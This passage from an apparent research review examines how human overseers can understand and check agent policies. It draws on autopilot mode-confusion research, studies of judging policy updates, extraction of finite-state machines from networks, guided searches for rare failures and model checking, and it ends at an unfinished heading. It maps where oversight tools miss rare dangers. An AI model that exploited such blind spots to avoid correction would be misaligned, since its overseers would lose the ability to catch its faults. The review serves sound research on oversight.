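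Participants saw the rules as formulas, indented English text or decision trees, and the format had no significant effect on accuracy. Within the range tested, the length of the rules and the depth of their nesting had no significant effect either. Familiarity with formal methods improved scores modestly. Participants were almost as confident when they were wrong as when they were right.

These results concern rules for a team's plans, not descriptions of a trained agent, and the questions were hard. A computer can check many such rules exhaustively and report a losing plan when there is one. The experiment therefore supports giving overseers the computer's counterexamples instead of asking them to find their own.

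### Noticing that an update did harm

Overseers also have to judge agents that change. *Assessing Policy Updates* (Solomon, Amir and Ben-Porat, 2025) studied whether people can tell when an update has made an agent worse. In its grid world, an agent earned points for collecting blue and green balls and lost points for red balls, lava and every step. Over five rounds, participants corrected the agent's moves. After each round, a program replaced the agent with whichever of several ready-made agents best matched their corrections. Most participants then compared the old and new agents side by side and chose which to keep, knowing that an update could make the agent worse. The researchers analysed data from 280 people.

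One group saw both agents on the board where its members had given the corrections. Another saw them on the board where the agents' scores differed most. A third saw them on a random board, and a fourth saw no comparison and received every update automatically. The researchers defined the better agent as the one with the better average score over 18 boards.

When an update had made the agent worse overall, people who saw the familiar board chose correctly 42.0% of the time, below the 50% expected from guessing. People who saw the contrasting board, which showed the largest difference, chose correctly 72.7% of the time. The familiar board was better for judging the agent's performance on that board alone. When an update had improved the agent's performance there, 89.8% of choices were correct with the familiar board, compared with 77.7% with the contrasting board.

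Some of the errors with the familiar board may have happened because people saw a real improvement and wrongly assumed that it would apply everywhere, not because they were careless. In the group that received every update, 74% of the updates improved performance on the board with the corrections, but only 65% improved it overall. An agent could therefore do better on the board where a person had corrected it and worse elsewhere.

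Participants' satisfaction again did not reflect their accuracy. The groups that saw comparisons were about equally satisfied with them, and people who saw the familiar board were more likely to say that it showed how their corrections had changed the agent. Asking participants which display was more helpful would not have revealed that the familiar board led people to accept most of the harmful updates.

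Unlike clips chosen by an agent's own values, the contrasting board could show a situation that the new agent handled badly without recognising the danger, because the program picked the board using the true scores. But a program that knows the true score on every board can calculate which agent is better without asking a person. The method would be more useful where a computer can detect that two agents behave differently but a person has to decide which behaviour is right.

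A comparison also cannot reveal a fault that both versions share. If the old robot and the new one both cross on ice, their scores there are the same, so the program has no basis for selecting an icy kerb to show the overseer.

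## Evidence from the cockpit

Airline pilots supervise a similar machine, the autopilot, for years, whereas participants in experiments on policy summaries usually know an agent for a few minutes. Pilots follow the autopilot through a simplified set of states called modes, each of which does one job, such as holding an altitude or descending at a chosen rate. They set targets, read the names of the current modes on a display, and have to anticipate the next change. The modes resemble the boxes of a policy diagram. Javaux (2005), in *Conception des pilotes automatiques et Facteurs Humains*, counts about 20 on the Boeing 737, 42 on the Airbus A340 and 44 on the A380.

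### One input with two results

Suppose an aircraft is climbing from 5,000 feet to 9,000 feet, the altitude the pilot has selected, and at 7,000 feet the autopilot switches by itself to a "capture" mode, which gradually flattens the climb so that the aircraft levels off at 9,000. At 8,500 feet, air traffic control tells the crew to descend. If the pilot selects 8,000 feet, the aircraft descends and levels off there. If the pilot selects 6,000 feet, the aircraft keeps climbing without leveling off.

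In an example from Degani and Heymann's *Pilot-Autopilot Interaction*, a pilot sets a new target altitude below the aircraft during an altitude capture. The same action can have two results, depending on the altitude at which capture began, here 7,000 feet. The autopilot accepts a new target above that altitude but cancels the capture if the target is below it. The starting altitude varies with the aircraft's altitude, climb rate and acceleration, and the display doesn't show it, so a pilot would have to read the altimeter at the moment the mode changed.

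In a report to NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System, a crew described climbing towards 27,000 feet when a controller told them to descend to 24,000. The aircraft was above 26,500 feet and already in capture mode. The first officer selected 24,000, but the aircraft kept climbing at about 300 feet per minute. No warning sounded, and neither pilot noticed until they were at 28,500 feet and the controller asked for their altitude.

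The fault resembles the one in the transmission, where the same push of the lever could lead to two different speeds. According to Degani and Heymann, neither the manual nor pilots' training mentioned the rule. Pilots would need both the rule and the starting altitude to predict whether the capture will take place, so providing only one would not be enough. Degani and Heymann suggest either teaching pilots the rule and displaying the altitude, or adding an indicator of whether the capture will take place. The indicator would spare pilots a calculation at a busy moment.

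Some pilots blamed themselves for being inattentive. Others reported a malfunction and asked a mechanic to repair the autopilot, which always passed its checks. Without a diagram, Kieras and Bovair's learners similarly decided that a working device was unreliable. Rushby, a computer scientist who later modelled the autopilot, describes the aircraft as one of the most widely deployed commercial types.

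### A descent that turned into a climb

Another surprise came from speed protection, a safety feature of the Airbus A320. In vertical-speed mode, the autopilot holds the rate of descent the pilot has chosen, while a second system adjusts the engines to control airspeed. Because the autopilot gives priority to the rate of descent, the aircraft may gain speed on a steep descent even with the engines idling. When the aircraft reached the maximum permitted speed, the original speed protection switched the autopilot to an "open" mode, which gives priority to airspeed.

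There are two such modes, open descent and open climb. The autopilot chose open descent if the selected altitude was below the aircraft and open climb if it was above. On an ordinary descent the selected altitude is below, so the aircraft simply descended less steeply. Crow, Javaux and Rushby (2000), in *Models and Mechanized Methods that Integrate Human Factors into Automation Design*, describe how the same feature could make an aircraft climb during an approach to landing:

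1. Air traffic control asks the crew to level off for a while. When they may descend again, the aircraft is too high and has to go down steeply.
2. The crew choose vertical-speed mode, as Airbus recommended. They also select the altitude to which they would climb if they had to abandon the landing, and this is above the aircraft.
3. They extend the flaps before the aircraft has slowed down enough. Extending the flaps lowers the maximum permitted speed, so the aircraft is suddenly too fast.
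4. The speed protection switches to an open mode. Because the selected altitude is above the aircraft, the autopilot chooses open climb.

To foresee the climb, the pilots would have to remember how the speed protection works, realise that extending the flaps will trigger it, and recall that the selected altitude is above them. Crow and colleagues think pilots are very unlikely to do all this before an action as routine as extending the flaps. They add that many pilots may never see the protection activate in their careers.

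The surprise nevertheless occurred several times in airline service. *Formal Modeling and Analysis for Interactive Hybrid Systems* (Bass, Feigh and colleagues, 2011) links it to Tarom Flight 381, an Airbus A310 with a similar protection that was approaching Paris Orly on 24 September 1994. The pilots disconnected the autopilot but left on the automatic throttle, which kept commanding high thrust. Apparently by accident, they also moved the trim, which holds the nose up or down, to its full nose-up setting. They then pushed against it with the controls, and when they stopped pushing, the aircraft pitched up violently and stalled. Javaux records no casualties. Such incidents show that the transition was dangerous, but without a count of similar approaches we can't tell how often it occurred.

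Airbus then changed the protection so that the autopilot stays in vertical-speed mode and adjusts the rate of descent to keep the aircraft below its maximum speed. Crow and colleagues write that the larger A330 and A340 had this new design by default, but Bass and colleagues list them among the aircraft with the old one.

With the new design, a pilot who has never heard of the protection is right to expect the aircraft to keep descending. Airbus changed the aircraft to match a simple mental model, much as *ATA* trains an agent to suit its diagram. The change also removed the dangerous transition, but a better match between an agent and its diagram does not guarantee that dangerous transitions are removed.

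### How rare transitions drop out of a pilot's model

In *Explaining Sarter & Woods' Classical Results* (1998), the work psychologist Denis Javaux tried to explain why experienced pilots have such gaps in their knowledge. He wrote out 44 transition rules for four modes of the Boeing 737's autopilot and estimated that a pilot would have to remember more than 100 rules, perhaps more than 200, for all the modes.

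He first measured how complicated each rule was. If a transition requires three conditions, a pilot can stop checking at the first one that is false. When each condition is equally likely to be true or false, the average number of checks is

1 + 1/2 + 1/4 = 1.75.

Pilots do have difficulty with the three rules that stood out as most complicated. But the measure could not predict which rules or conditions pilots would forget, so Javaux turned to how often they encounter each one.

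In Javaux's account, pilots remember a rare transition only weakly, and some don't know that it exists. They also tend to forget that something is a condition for a transition if it is almost always true when the transition occurs, even if they use the rule on every flight. Javaux calls both effects "frequential simplification".

Pressing the altitude-hold switch normally keeps the aircraft at its current altitude, but it doesn't work when the autopilot is following the glideslope, a radio beam that guides the aircraft down to the runway. Pilots seldom want to hold their altitude at that point, so they come to remember only that pressing the switch holds the altitude. When they do want to hold altitude on the glideslope, they may press the switch repeatedly without success.

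The same process could affect an overseer who has studied an accurate diagram of the delivery robot. The full rule is that the robot crosses safely if there is no ice. There is no ice on 99% of visits, so after a few months the overseer may remember only that the robot crosses safely. Topin and Veloso's program can omit the icy kerb for a similar reason.

Pilots also merge rules that look alike, which Javaux calls "inferential simplification". In several modes, the 737 levels off by itself at the selected altitude. After an abandoned landing with both autopilots on, it does so only if the selected altitude was more than 1,000 feet above the aircraft when the climb began and the trim is suitable for flying with one autopilot. Abandoned landings are rare and both conditions are usually met, so pilots tend to expect the aircraft to level off as it does in the other modes. If either condition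 fails, it climbs past the selected altitude.

This second process may be harder to detect because it leaves a false belief instead of a gap. A pilot who has filled in a forgotten rule from a similar one has no reason to look it up, unlike a pilot who knows they have forgotten it. An overseer of several robots could make the same mistake by assuming that all of them wait for ice to clear because most do.

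Practice can also strengthen the wrong rule. Pilots usually train for abandoned take-offs at high speed, the most dangerous case. At high speed on the 737, pulling the thrust levers back also disconnects the automatic throttle. Below 64 knots, the automatic throttle stays connected and pushes the levers forward again if the pilot lets go. Even a pilot who has learned the high-speed procedure perfectly can therefore make the mistake of letting go in the easier, low-speed case.

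Javaux called these results preliminary. He relied on instructors to estimate the frequencies, and he already knew many of the difficulties that the theory was meant to explain. More persuasively, the theory predicted several difficulties that nobody had reported to him, and instructors then confirmed them. Bass and colleagues later wrote that he had validated both processes, but they gave no figures.

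### Finding the mismatch by exhaustive search

Engineers can compare the autopilot with a simplified model of what a pilot expects, rather than wait for pilots to report a surprise. Crow and colleagues did this for the A320 with Murphi, a program that explores every state a system can reach. They described the autopilot with six variables: vertical mode, selected altitude, maximum permitted speed, current speed, phase of flight and flap position. They gave each variable only a few values. For example, they represented the current speed only as above or below the limit.

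About ten rules described what could happen next, such as extending the flaps or selecting a new altitude. The program tried these rules in every possible order to check a single requirement, that the autopilot never switch to open climb during a descent. It found the sequence that leads to the surprise. When the researchers replaced the old speed protection with the new design and repeated the search, the program found no violation.

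They then added a pilot's mental model that lacked the rare switch to open climb. The program found an error state in which the pilot's model was still in vertical-speed mode while the autopilot was in open climb. As with the transmission, the rarity of the transition did not affect the search.

Crow and colleagues acknowledge that they reconstructed a known problem. They knew which requirement to check and which transition to leave out of the pilot's model. The search shows that a pilot with that model would be surprised, but not how many pilots have that model or what they would do next.

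The model also left out the aircraft's movement. Pilots may be surprised by a climb they can feel or see on their instruments, whatever mode the autopilot is in. Bass and colleagues therefore added numbers for airspeed, altitude and pitch (the angle of the nose). Their first search found a climb during a descent, but the airspeed had jumped from 200 to 401 in a single step and later fell to zero. After they limited how fast the speed could change and tied altitude more closely to pitch, the search produced a plausible version of the A320 surprise. The simulated aircraft began to descend from 3,000 feet with 3,291 feet selected, then climbed after the pilots extended the flaps.

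The absurd first result is a false alarm, which occurs because the model allows more than the real machine can do. Simulation is more realistic but can test only some of the possible flights. *Example of a Complementary Use of Model Checking and Human Performance Simulation* (Gelman, Feigh and Rushby, 2014) applied both methods to the old speed protection. Both found the surprise behind the Tarom incident, and simulation also found others.

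### The smallest model that is still safe

If pilots inevitably simplify, it would help to know which simplifications are harmless. Javaux studied this question for Airbus, using the autopilot of the A340-200/300. He tried to find the smallest safe mental model, the least a pilot needs to know to fly the aircraft safely and competently.

Crow and colleagues describe how seven Airbus instructors and test pilots considered 268 ways in which the autopilot could change mode. For each condition in each transition, they rated how important it was for safety that the pilot knew about it, from 1 (not at all important) to 4 (very important). Conditions with an average rating below 2.5, the middle of the scale, could be left out.

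One transition puts both autopilots in control together, as for an automatic landing. The experts rated three conditions at 3.0 or more: pressing both autopilot buttons, having the approach mode armed or engaged, and keeping the speed within limits. They rated four others at 1.8 or less: the limits on pitch, the limits on bank, and the facts that both autopilots can also work together after an abandoned landing and on the runway. The smallest safe model of this transition therefore leaves out those four.

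This is a better principle for trimming a diagram than leaving out what seldom happens. By the experts' standard, ice would stay in the delivery robot's diagram even if it appeared on only one visit in 1,000, because an overseer who doesn't know about it may allow a collision. The method still depends on the experts thinking of the danger. They said they had looked for hazardous situations by drawing on their own experience and on accidents and incidents they remembered. Crow and colleagues warn that this approach is neither systematic nor exhaustive, and that it missed the A320's unexpected climb.

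The frequency effects that Javaux found in other pilots may also affect experts' memories. An expert who has never seen a transition may not imagine the flight on which it matters. Experts who rate the conditions one by one may also judge a condition harmless when it is dangerous in combination with others. The A320's choice of open climb, for example, was dangerous only in combination with a descent, early flaps and an unusual altitude setting.

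The experts agreed about some transitions and differed widely about others, and an average can conceal a well-founded minority view. Suppose one of the seven remembers a near-accident and rates a condition 4, while the other six rate it 2. The average is 16/7, or about 2.3, so the condition is left out. Keeping any condition that at least one expert rates 4 would prevent this omission, but it would also make the model larger.

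Crow and colleagues proposed checking the results by computer. A program would run a pilot's model containing only the highly rated conditions alongside the full autopilot, look for dangerous differences, and then try larger or smaller models. They had not yet done this for the A340. The check would find sequences of events without relying on experts' memories, but someone would still have to define which differences are dangerous.

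### What pilots could explain

Mauro, Loukopoulou and Trippe tested pilots' knowledge directly in a larger study, *Understanding Pilots’ Explanations of Automation Surprises*. They gave questionnaires to 202 airline pilots and got 178 usable responses. The pilots read about events in which a properly working autopilot had done something unexpected, and gave as many explanations as they could. All 178 explained the take-off event in the table below, and 89 explained each of the others.

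| What the autopilot did | All explanations right | Some right | None right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flew through the radio beam that marks the runway's centreline after a sharp turn | 83.1% | 7.9% | 9.0% |
| Kept climbing after the pilot selected a lower altitude during capture | 49.4% | 9.0% | 41.6% |
| Did not turn when asked to immediately after take-off | 48.3% | 19.7% | 32.0% |
| Did not join the approach to a new runway | 29.2% | 12.4% | 58.4% |
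| Missed the required altitudes on a programmed descent | 21.3% | 18.0% | 60.7% |

The abstract gives a range of 19% to 86%, but those figures match the numbers of pilots, not the percentages.

Mauro and colleagues attribute the pattern to complexity. The easiest event closely resembles one in manual flying, where a pilot who approaches the beam too fast and at too sharp an angle will also overshoot it. The next two depend on autopilot rules that have no close equivalent in manual flying. The hardest two depend on stored data and calculations that pilots cannot see. People therefore seem to explain a machine best when it faces the same problems they do. Such familiarity would not help them explain the delivery robot on ice, where a sensible person would wait.

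Captains averaged 10,854 flying hours and first officers 2,418, but rank, years of flying, total hours and recent hours did not predict how well pilots did. Nor did experience with automation, where the trend was slightly negative but not statistically significant. This fits Javaux's theory, because thousands of ordinary flights give a pilot little practice with rare transitions. But the events also differed in complexity, so the survey cannot separate the effect of complexity from that of rarity.

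Most pilots thought they knew a moderate or large amount about automation, and fewer than 5% said they knew little. Although the instructions asked for as many explanations as possible, 85% of pilots gave an average of two or fewer per event, which is consistent with the tendency to stop after building one mental model. Pilots who considered the flight computer more predictable gave better explanations, so their impressions of the machine had some value.

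Even the pilots who scored well may not have been able to predict what the autopilot would do. The researchers accepted an accurate cause even if the pilot didn't explain how it produced the result. For altitude capture, they describe the cause as the autopilot no longer responding to new inputs once it is in capture mode. But the autopilot that Degani and Heymann studied does respond if the new altitude is above the point where capture began. A pilot could therefore explain one surprise acceptably and still predict the next one wrongly. The questionnaire also warned pilots that the events might not apply to the aircraft they currently flew, so low scores don't always mean they misunderstood their own autopilot.

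### Surprises soon after training

If forgetting were the only problem, pilots who had just learned about a hidden transition should cope with it. Pizziol, Tessier and Dehais (2014), in *Petri net-based modelling of human–automation conflicts in aviation*, tested ten pilots, mostly less experienced with automation than airline crews, on an autopilot designed for the study. The researchers had used a formal model of the autopilot to identify three transitions that pilots might miss. The pilots studied the autopilot's logic in a 20-minute tutorial and had to recall it correctly at least twice. They then trained for an hour in a flight simulator, where they practised recovering from all three transitions. The 15-minute test started immediately afterwards.

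In the first situation, a controller told the pilots to level off because another aircraft was close above them. They were flying near the maximum speed, so the autopilot began to climb to slow the aircraft down. One of the ten pilots had reduced speed in time to prevent this. Of the other nine, one kept a safe distance. The other eight climbed too high and said afterwards that they hadn't noticed.

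In the second situation, the autopilot disconnected after the aircraft briefly flew too fast, just before it was due to level off. All ten pilots noticed because they were nearing their target altitude and watching the altimeter closely, and seven corrected the problem in time. In the third, the autopilot levelled off when it should have been descending. Only one of the nine pilots who encountered this solved it, and only one participant said afterwards that they had understood what the autopilot was doing. The others thought it had failed.

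The pilots knew the rules but often didn't apply them when it mattered. In the first situation they were busy entering instructions from air traffic control shortly after take-off. This adds to Javaux's account, because a person may remember a transition when asked about it and still not think of it at work. It also weakens the case for using a quiz to show that an overseer is ready. The depot manager might explain the icy kerb correctly in training but fail to think of it on a hectic morning.

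The experiment had ten pilots and no untrained group for comparison, so it can't show how much the training helped. Every pilot also met the situations in the same order, and the researchers had assumed in advance that pilots would miss the first transition because the display signalled it poorly. Pizziol and colleagues list three remedies: changing the transition, improving the display and repeating the training. They consider the first the most effective where it is possible. For the third situation, they suggest a message stating why the autopilot has levelled off.

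### What differs for a learned policy

Pilots train for years, retrain regularly, and can often count on a colleague or an air traffic controller to notice a mistake. Most lay overseers will have less preparation, so pilots' difficulties suggest that a short course may not give an overseer a reliable mental model. However, a pilot has to remember far more rules than there are arrows in a small policy diagram.

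Pilots also worked from memory, whereas most participants in experiments on policy diagrams could look at the diagram while answering. An overseer who keeps the diagram in view is less prone to the forgetting that Javaux describes. But the diagram helps only if the overseer consults it at the right moment, and the careless robot doesn't signal when to look. An alert when the robot detects ice would be more useful than the diagram alone.

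The biggest difference is that engineers design an autopilot's transitions, while a reinforcement-learning agent acquires its policy through training. The A320's designers decided that it should compare the selected altitude with its current one, so Crow and colleagues could write that rule into their model. A neural network contains no list of such rules. Researchers have to analyse the network or infer rules from its recorded behaviour, which may not include rare cases.

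Even for a designed machine, the written rules can be hard to obtain. Javaux found that the 737's operations manual was sometimes incomplete, inconsistent or wrong. He needed the maintenance training manual, interviews with instructors and an engineer, and simulator sessions to complete his description.

Learned policies also differ from cockpit automation in how they are repaired. Airbus could replace one transition rule in the A320's speed protection without changing the others, but retraining a robot to wait at an icy kerb may also change what it does elsewhere. Its overseers would then need a new diagram and have to unlearn parts of the old one.

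## Machine searches for rare failures

Researchers who study a neural network don't have written rules like those Crow and colleagues had for the A320's autopilot. Instead, they extract a simpler machine from the network, search for situations in which the agent fails, or calculate every outcome within a model of the agent's surroundings. These studies can reveal behaviour that a policy diagram leaves out, and they suggest ways to repair the diagram.

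### Small machines extracted from large networks

Some agents use a recurrent network, which carries a list of numbers from one step to the next as a memory, so their next action can depend on earlier events as well as the current screen. In *Learning Finite State Representations of Recurrent Policy Networks*, Koul, Fern and Greydanus (2018) convert such a network into a finite-state machine, which can be drawn as a diagram. Each box is a state of the memory, labelled with an action, and each arrow is labelled with an observation. They first add two small networks that round the memory and the observations to codes made of −1, 0 and 1. They then run the agent and record every code and transition that occurs. Finally, they use a standard algorithm to merge states if the same later observations would always produce the same later actions.

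For an agent that plays Pong perfectly, this reduced 380 states to 4 without losing a point. For Bowling, the final machine had only one kind of observation, so the agent was ignoring the screen and playing a fixed sequence of actions. Koul and colleagues note that this is not obvious from watching the agent play.

The extraction can also lose behaviour. In Breakout, where the player knocks out a wall of bricks, the original agent scored 773 but the extracted machines scored between 377 and 423. The player has to press the fire button to continue after clearing the first board, but the extracted policy didn't press it, so the game timed out. Koul and colleagues attribute this to poor encoding of rare parts of the game. One missing button press would hardly change a fidelity score, but it was easy to find by letting the machine play, much as Climent and colleagues tested their diagrams on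 the pole.

Even a perfectly extracted machine would not show the careless delivery robot's fault. The robot crosses whether it observes ice or dry ground, so the algorithm merges the two observations into one. The machine also has no box for a collision, because its boxes represent states of the agent's memory, not of the road.

### A decision in Pong that made no difference

In *Re-understanding Finite-State Representations of Recurrent Policy Networks*, Danesh, Koul and colleagues (2020) argue that merging equivalent states can make a machine harder to understand. One of their Pong machines has 384 states, which the standard algorithm reduces to 4. Frames from very different moments of play then lead to the same state, and a person cannot easily see what those frames have in common.

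Danesh and colleagues therefore keep the full machine and simplify only the drawing. For example, they replace an unbranched run of states with a single arrow labeled with the run's length, and they combine parallel arrows. In Pong, this leaves one decision point (a table in the paper lists two), where the agent's next state depends on what it sees. The agent reaches this point once per round and then enters one of three loops.

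The frames that lead to two of these loops look almost identical, but the ball's starting position differs very slightly between odd and even rounds, and the agent was responding to that difference. A program that highlights the pixels behind the agent's choice marked the ball and the tips of the paddles, which a person could easily mistake for evidence of a tactic.

To find out whether the choice matters, Danesh and colleagues remove branches one at a time, starting with those the agent uses least. Wherever the machine would have taken a removed branch, it takes the most common one instead. They keep the removal if the average score stays within a set tolerance. In Pong, only one branch remained and the score was still 21. All seven Atari agents they studied could play at least as well with a fixed sequence of actions.

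This is a good test of whether an observation affects the score, and Danesh and colleagues do not intend it to preserve the agent's behaviour. Using it to trim a diagram for an overseer would be dangerous. For example, a careful robot might wait at an icy kerb. Waiting there is its rarest branch, so the program tries removing it first and makes the robot cross. Crossing lowers the expected score by only 0.08 points per visit, which a small tolerance could allow. Even with no tolerance, a trial of 100 visits has an 82% chance of containing no collision, in which case the program would remove the branch and the diagram would wrongly show the robot crossing without waiting.

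The seven games also had no randomness. When Danesh and colleagues tried versions with randomness, different runs mostly passed through different states, and the machines were hard to analyse. Danesh and colleagues developed the method for researchers and advanced practitioners, so their success with it is not evidence that lay overseers could use it.

### Searching for situations in which an agent fails

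Random testing can miss a rare failure even when the test is as long as the agent's training. Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2018), in *Rigorous Agent Evaluation*, trained a simulated humanoid to stand without falling. It fell about once in 110,000 episodes. To have a 95% chance of seeing a fall, a tester would need more than 300,000 random episodes, more than the researchers used to train it. When they compared 50 versions of the agent by random testing, 36 never fell, so the test could not rank those 36.

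Earlier versions of the agent fell more often, so the researchers trained a network on those falls to predict the risk from each starting position. A search program draws many starting positions, runs the agent from the one with the highest predicted risk, and repeats this until the agent fails. The search took a median of 33 episodes instead of 110,000 for the humanoid, and 5 instead of 1,000 for a simulated car. For the humanoid, this cut the expected time from 77 hours to 6 minutes, plus 70 minutes to train the predictor.

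The method assumes that the finished agent fails in ways related to its earlier failures. If the delivery robot trained only in summer, its records contain no collisions on ice that would lead the predictor to direct the search toward icy conditions.

A guided search also makes failures more common than they are in ordinary running. Importance sampling corrects for this by giving each result a weight, which is the natural frequency of the situation divided by its frequency in the test. Suppose an engineer tests the careless robot on 1,000 visits and arranges for ice on half of them. About 100 visits end in a collision. Ice is naturally present on 1% of visits, so each collision has a weight of 0.01/0.5 = 0.02, and the estimated risk is

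100 × 0.02 / 1,000 = 0.002.

This matches the true average. In 1,000 ordinary visits, the engineer would expect two collisions, and the estimate's margin of error would be about 0.003, which is larger than the risk itself. With ice on half the visits, the margin is about 0.0004. For the humanoid, Uesato and colleagues needed 15,000 guided episodes, compared with 510,000 random ones, to estimate the risk to within a factor of three with 95% confidence. *Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets* (2026) proposes a version with guarantees for a limited number of samples.

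Newer searches make more use of the training records. *DreamTest* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses them to train a network that simulates a whole episode from its starting conditions, including the agent's actions. Each method in the comparison could propose 50 test runs. The best version of DreamTest found an average of 14.5 new failures in a parking task, 21.5 for a humanoid and 12.2 in a driving task, compared with 11.2, 17.6 and 6.8 for the best rival. The difference for the humanoid was not statistically significant. Random testing found an average of 0.5 in the parking task.

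Xu and colleagues also found that training records go out of date. When the fully trained parking agent repeated old episodes, 71 recorded failures became successes and 20 recorded successes became failures. A diagram based on old outcomes could therefore show dangers the agent has since learned to avoid and omit new ones.

The same kind of search works on commercial systems. Warner, Eddy and colleagues (2026), in *Importance Sampling and PCA for Finding Failures in Commercial Autonomous Vehicles*, tested the planner of a self-driving truck in simulation. The planner chooses paths using a hierarchy of rules, but the search treats it as a black box, as it would a neural network. In each run, another vehicle cut in front of the truck while a program added errors to the truck's estimate of that vehicle's position. Random errors caused no collisions in 2,000 runs. A program that learned to cause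 collisions did so in 94.6% of 300 runs, and another, designed to find varied and likely failures, succeeded in about 3%.

Neither percentage is the truck's crash rate, because the programs chose the errors. The program with the 94.6% success rate tended to find the same pattern of failure repeatedly, so a large collection of failures may contain few different kinds. *Robust Planning for Autonomous Vehicles with Diffusion-Based Failure Samplers* (2025) reports that a single model trained on four traffic scenarios concentrated on the one with the most failures and missed others, so the researchers trained a separate model for each scenario. In *Diffusion Models for Safety Validation of Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025), a similar model captured most kinds of failure but missed a few very rare ones.

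*Failure-Based Testing for Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2026) recommends spreading tests evenly over the possible situations if nobody knows where the failures are. This avoids relying on old failures, but the tests may still miss a small region such as "ice at this kerb".

### Calculating every outcome within a model

Model checking replaces sampling with an exhaustive calculation. Marzari, Bartocci and Marchesini (2026), in *A Survey on the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Policies*, distinguish checks of a single decision from checks of behaviour over time. A single-decision check could determine whether any sensor reading that an icy kerb might produce would lead the network to select "cross". It needs no model of the road, but it doesn't cover what happens after the decision. A check over time does, so it needs a description of how the environment responds, which most methods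 assume is known or accurate.

Exact checks become impractical for large networks because the time they need can grow exponentially with the network's size. Marzari and colleagues report a benchmark in which an exact method took 6,352 seconds to map all the inputs that lead to unsafe actions, while an approximate method mapped 90.8% of the unsafe region in 12.8 seconds. A rare hazard could be in the part the approximate method missed. Marzari and colleagues list rare events over long periods among the open problems.

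Checks over time have worked on problems of moderate size, such as Gross's bridge chain with 27,856 states. *Formally Verifying and Explaining Sepsis Treatment Policies with COOL-MC* (Gross, 2026) applied the same tool to a policy that chooses fluids and blood-pressure drugs for patients with sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The policy's chain has 717 states and 35,045 transitions. The calculated probability of survival is 0.8751, the highest any policy can achieve in this model. Gross also found that the policy relied mainly on the previous dose of fluid rather than the patient's changing condition, so it may do worse outside the model.

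The figure of 0.8751 is exact for the model but not for real patients. Each clinical state is a cluster of similar cases from about 17,000 patient records, and the probabilities reflect treatment between 2001 and 2012. If a cluster mixes patients with different risks, the calculation uses their average, as it would for the merged kerb box, and model checking cannot recover the differences.

Analysts can also use a checked model to ask "what if" questions. In a study of a policy for ordering blood platelets, which expire within about five days, Gross calculated a 2.9% probability of running out and a 1.1% probability of filling the store within 200 steps. Replacing medium-large orders with smaller ones left both figures almost unchanged. Such results would help an overseer who is considering overriding the agent.

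The tool saves memory by building only the states that the policy can reach. Building the whole decision process exhausts a computer's memory sooner, according to *Probabilistic Model Checking of Stochastic Reinforcement Learning Policies* (2024). *Verifying Memoryless Sequential Decision-making of Large Language Models* (Gross, Spieker and Gotlieb, 2025) extends the approach to language models that choose actions in small tasks, such as crossing a frozen lake on a four-by-four grid. The method requires a complete model of the task, fixed random seeds and a policy with no memory of earlier steps.

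### Giving harm its own box

The simplest way to repair a policy diagram is to mark every harmful state before grouping begins and prevent the program from merging harmful states with harmless ones. Gross similarly labels states of death and severe organ failure in the sepsis model so that the computer can calculate the probability of reaching them.

Giving each kind of harm its own box creates no false alarms by itself. Someone still has to list the harms, and a diagram drawn from a log can show a collision only if the log contains one. A separate collision box also preserves the outcome but not its cause, because the diagram can still merge the two kerbs into one box, with 0.002 on the arrow from that box to the collision.

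Gross tested the labels in calculations, not on people reading a diagram. The closest evidence from people comes from Liu and colleagues, who found that nearly all of their students could read a failure probability from a box.

### Splitting a box that hides a danger

Counterexample-guided refinement uses failed checks to decide which boxes to split. Suppose the robot's diagram has four boxes: the approach, the kerb, the far side and a collision. An arrow joins one box to another if at least one grounded state in the first allows the transition, so the diagram includes every path the robot can take and possibly some it can't. An engineer wants to prove that the robot never collides on dry ground.

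1. The computer looks for a route to a collision and finds one from the approach through the kerb.
2. It follows this route in the detailed model, with dry ground. The robot reaches the dry kerb, which cannot lead to a collision, so the route is a false alarm.
3. The computer splits the kerb box, because the state the robot reached is different from the state that leads to a collision. The dry kerb and the icy kerb now have separate boxes.
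4. It searches again. Every route to a collision now passes through the icy kerb, which proves that the robot is safe on dry ground.
5. The engineer then asks whether the robot can collide in any weather. The computer finds the route through the icy kerb, and the detailed model confirms that it is real, with a probability of 0.01 × 0.2 = 0.002 per visit.

The order of the questions affects the diagram. If the engineer had started with "any weather", the route through the merged kerb box would have been real, because that box includes the icy kerb. The usual procedure stops when it finds a real failure, so it would have left the two kerbs in one box. For a diagram that people will read, the program should continue after that and separate the states that can lead to the harm from those that cannot.

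At the kerb, this repair adds one box. In the worst case, it could split the diagram until every grounded state has its own box. Marzari and colleagues describe a related method that repeatedly splits a network's range of inputs, and the number of checks it needs can also grow exponentially. Refinement removes false alarms, but it may add a box for a one-in-a-billion danger as easily as for the ice. It also needs a detailed model that already includes ice.

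Marzari and colleagues compare verification methods by measures such as running time and coverage, which do not measure whether people understand the results. Redelmeier and colleagues' experiments with doctors suggest that splitting "at the kerb" into named cases would make readers take the icy case more seriously. But those doctors read lists of diagnoses, and a diagram with many more boxes could be harder to follow.

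### Ranking arrows by probability times harm

A diagram that is still too large needs trimming. Programs often keep only the most probable arrows. At the approach, this keeps the arrow to the dry kerb (probability 0.99) and drops the one to the icy kerb (0.01). Ranking the arrows by probability times the expected harm that follows reverses their order, because the dry kerb scores 0.99 × 0 = 0 and the icy kerb scores 0.01 × 8 = 0.08.

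For arrows further along, the probability must include the chance of reaching the state where the arrow starts. The arrow from the icy kerb to a collision scores 0.01 × 0.2 × 40, again 0.08. Using only the 0.2 on the arrow would overstate its contribution to the average loss a hundredfold.

This repair adds no boxes, but someone must assign a penalty to every harm. Suppose the depot also sets a penalty of 1 point for each late parcel, and 10% of parcels are late. Lateness then scores 0.1 and ranks above the collision, which scores 0.08. If the depot raises the collision penalty from 40 points to 400, the collision scores 0.8 and ranks first. The penalty used in training may not reflect how serious an overseer would consider the harm.

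Warner and colleagues keep likelihood and severity separate by plotting one against the other for each simulated collision. They measure severity by the squared difference in speed between the vehicles. More severe collisions tended to be less likely. A policy diagram could similarly keep an arrow if it scores highly on either measure, but it would then have more arrows and more warnings about unlikely dangers.

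Amir and Amir's experiments with video clips offer some indirect support for ranking by harm, since people chose better agents after seeing moments when a wrong action would do serious harm. But the clips were selected without regard to probability, and the participants did not read diagrams. Ranking also cannot flag a transition that is missing from the log, because its estimated probability, and therefore its score, is zero.

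### Printing a bound for an arrow nobody has seen

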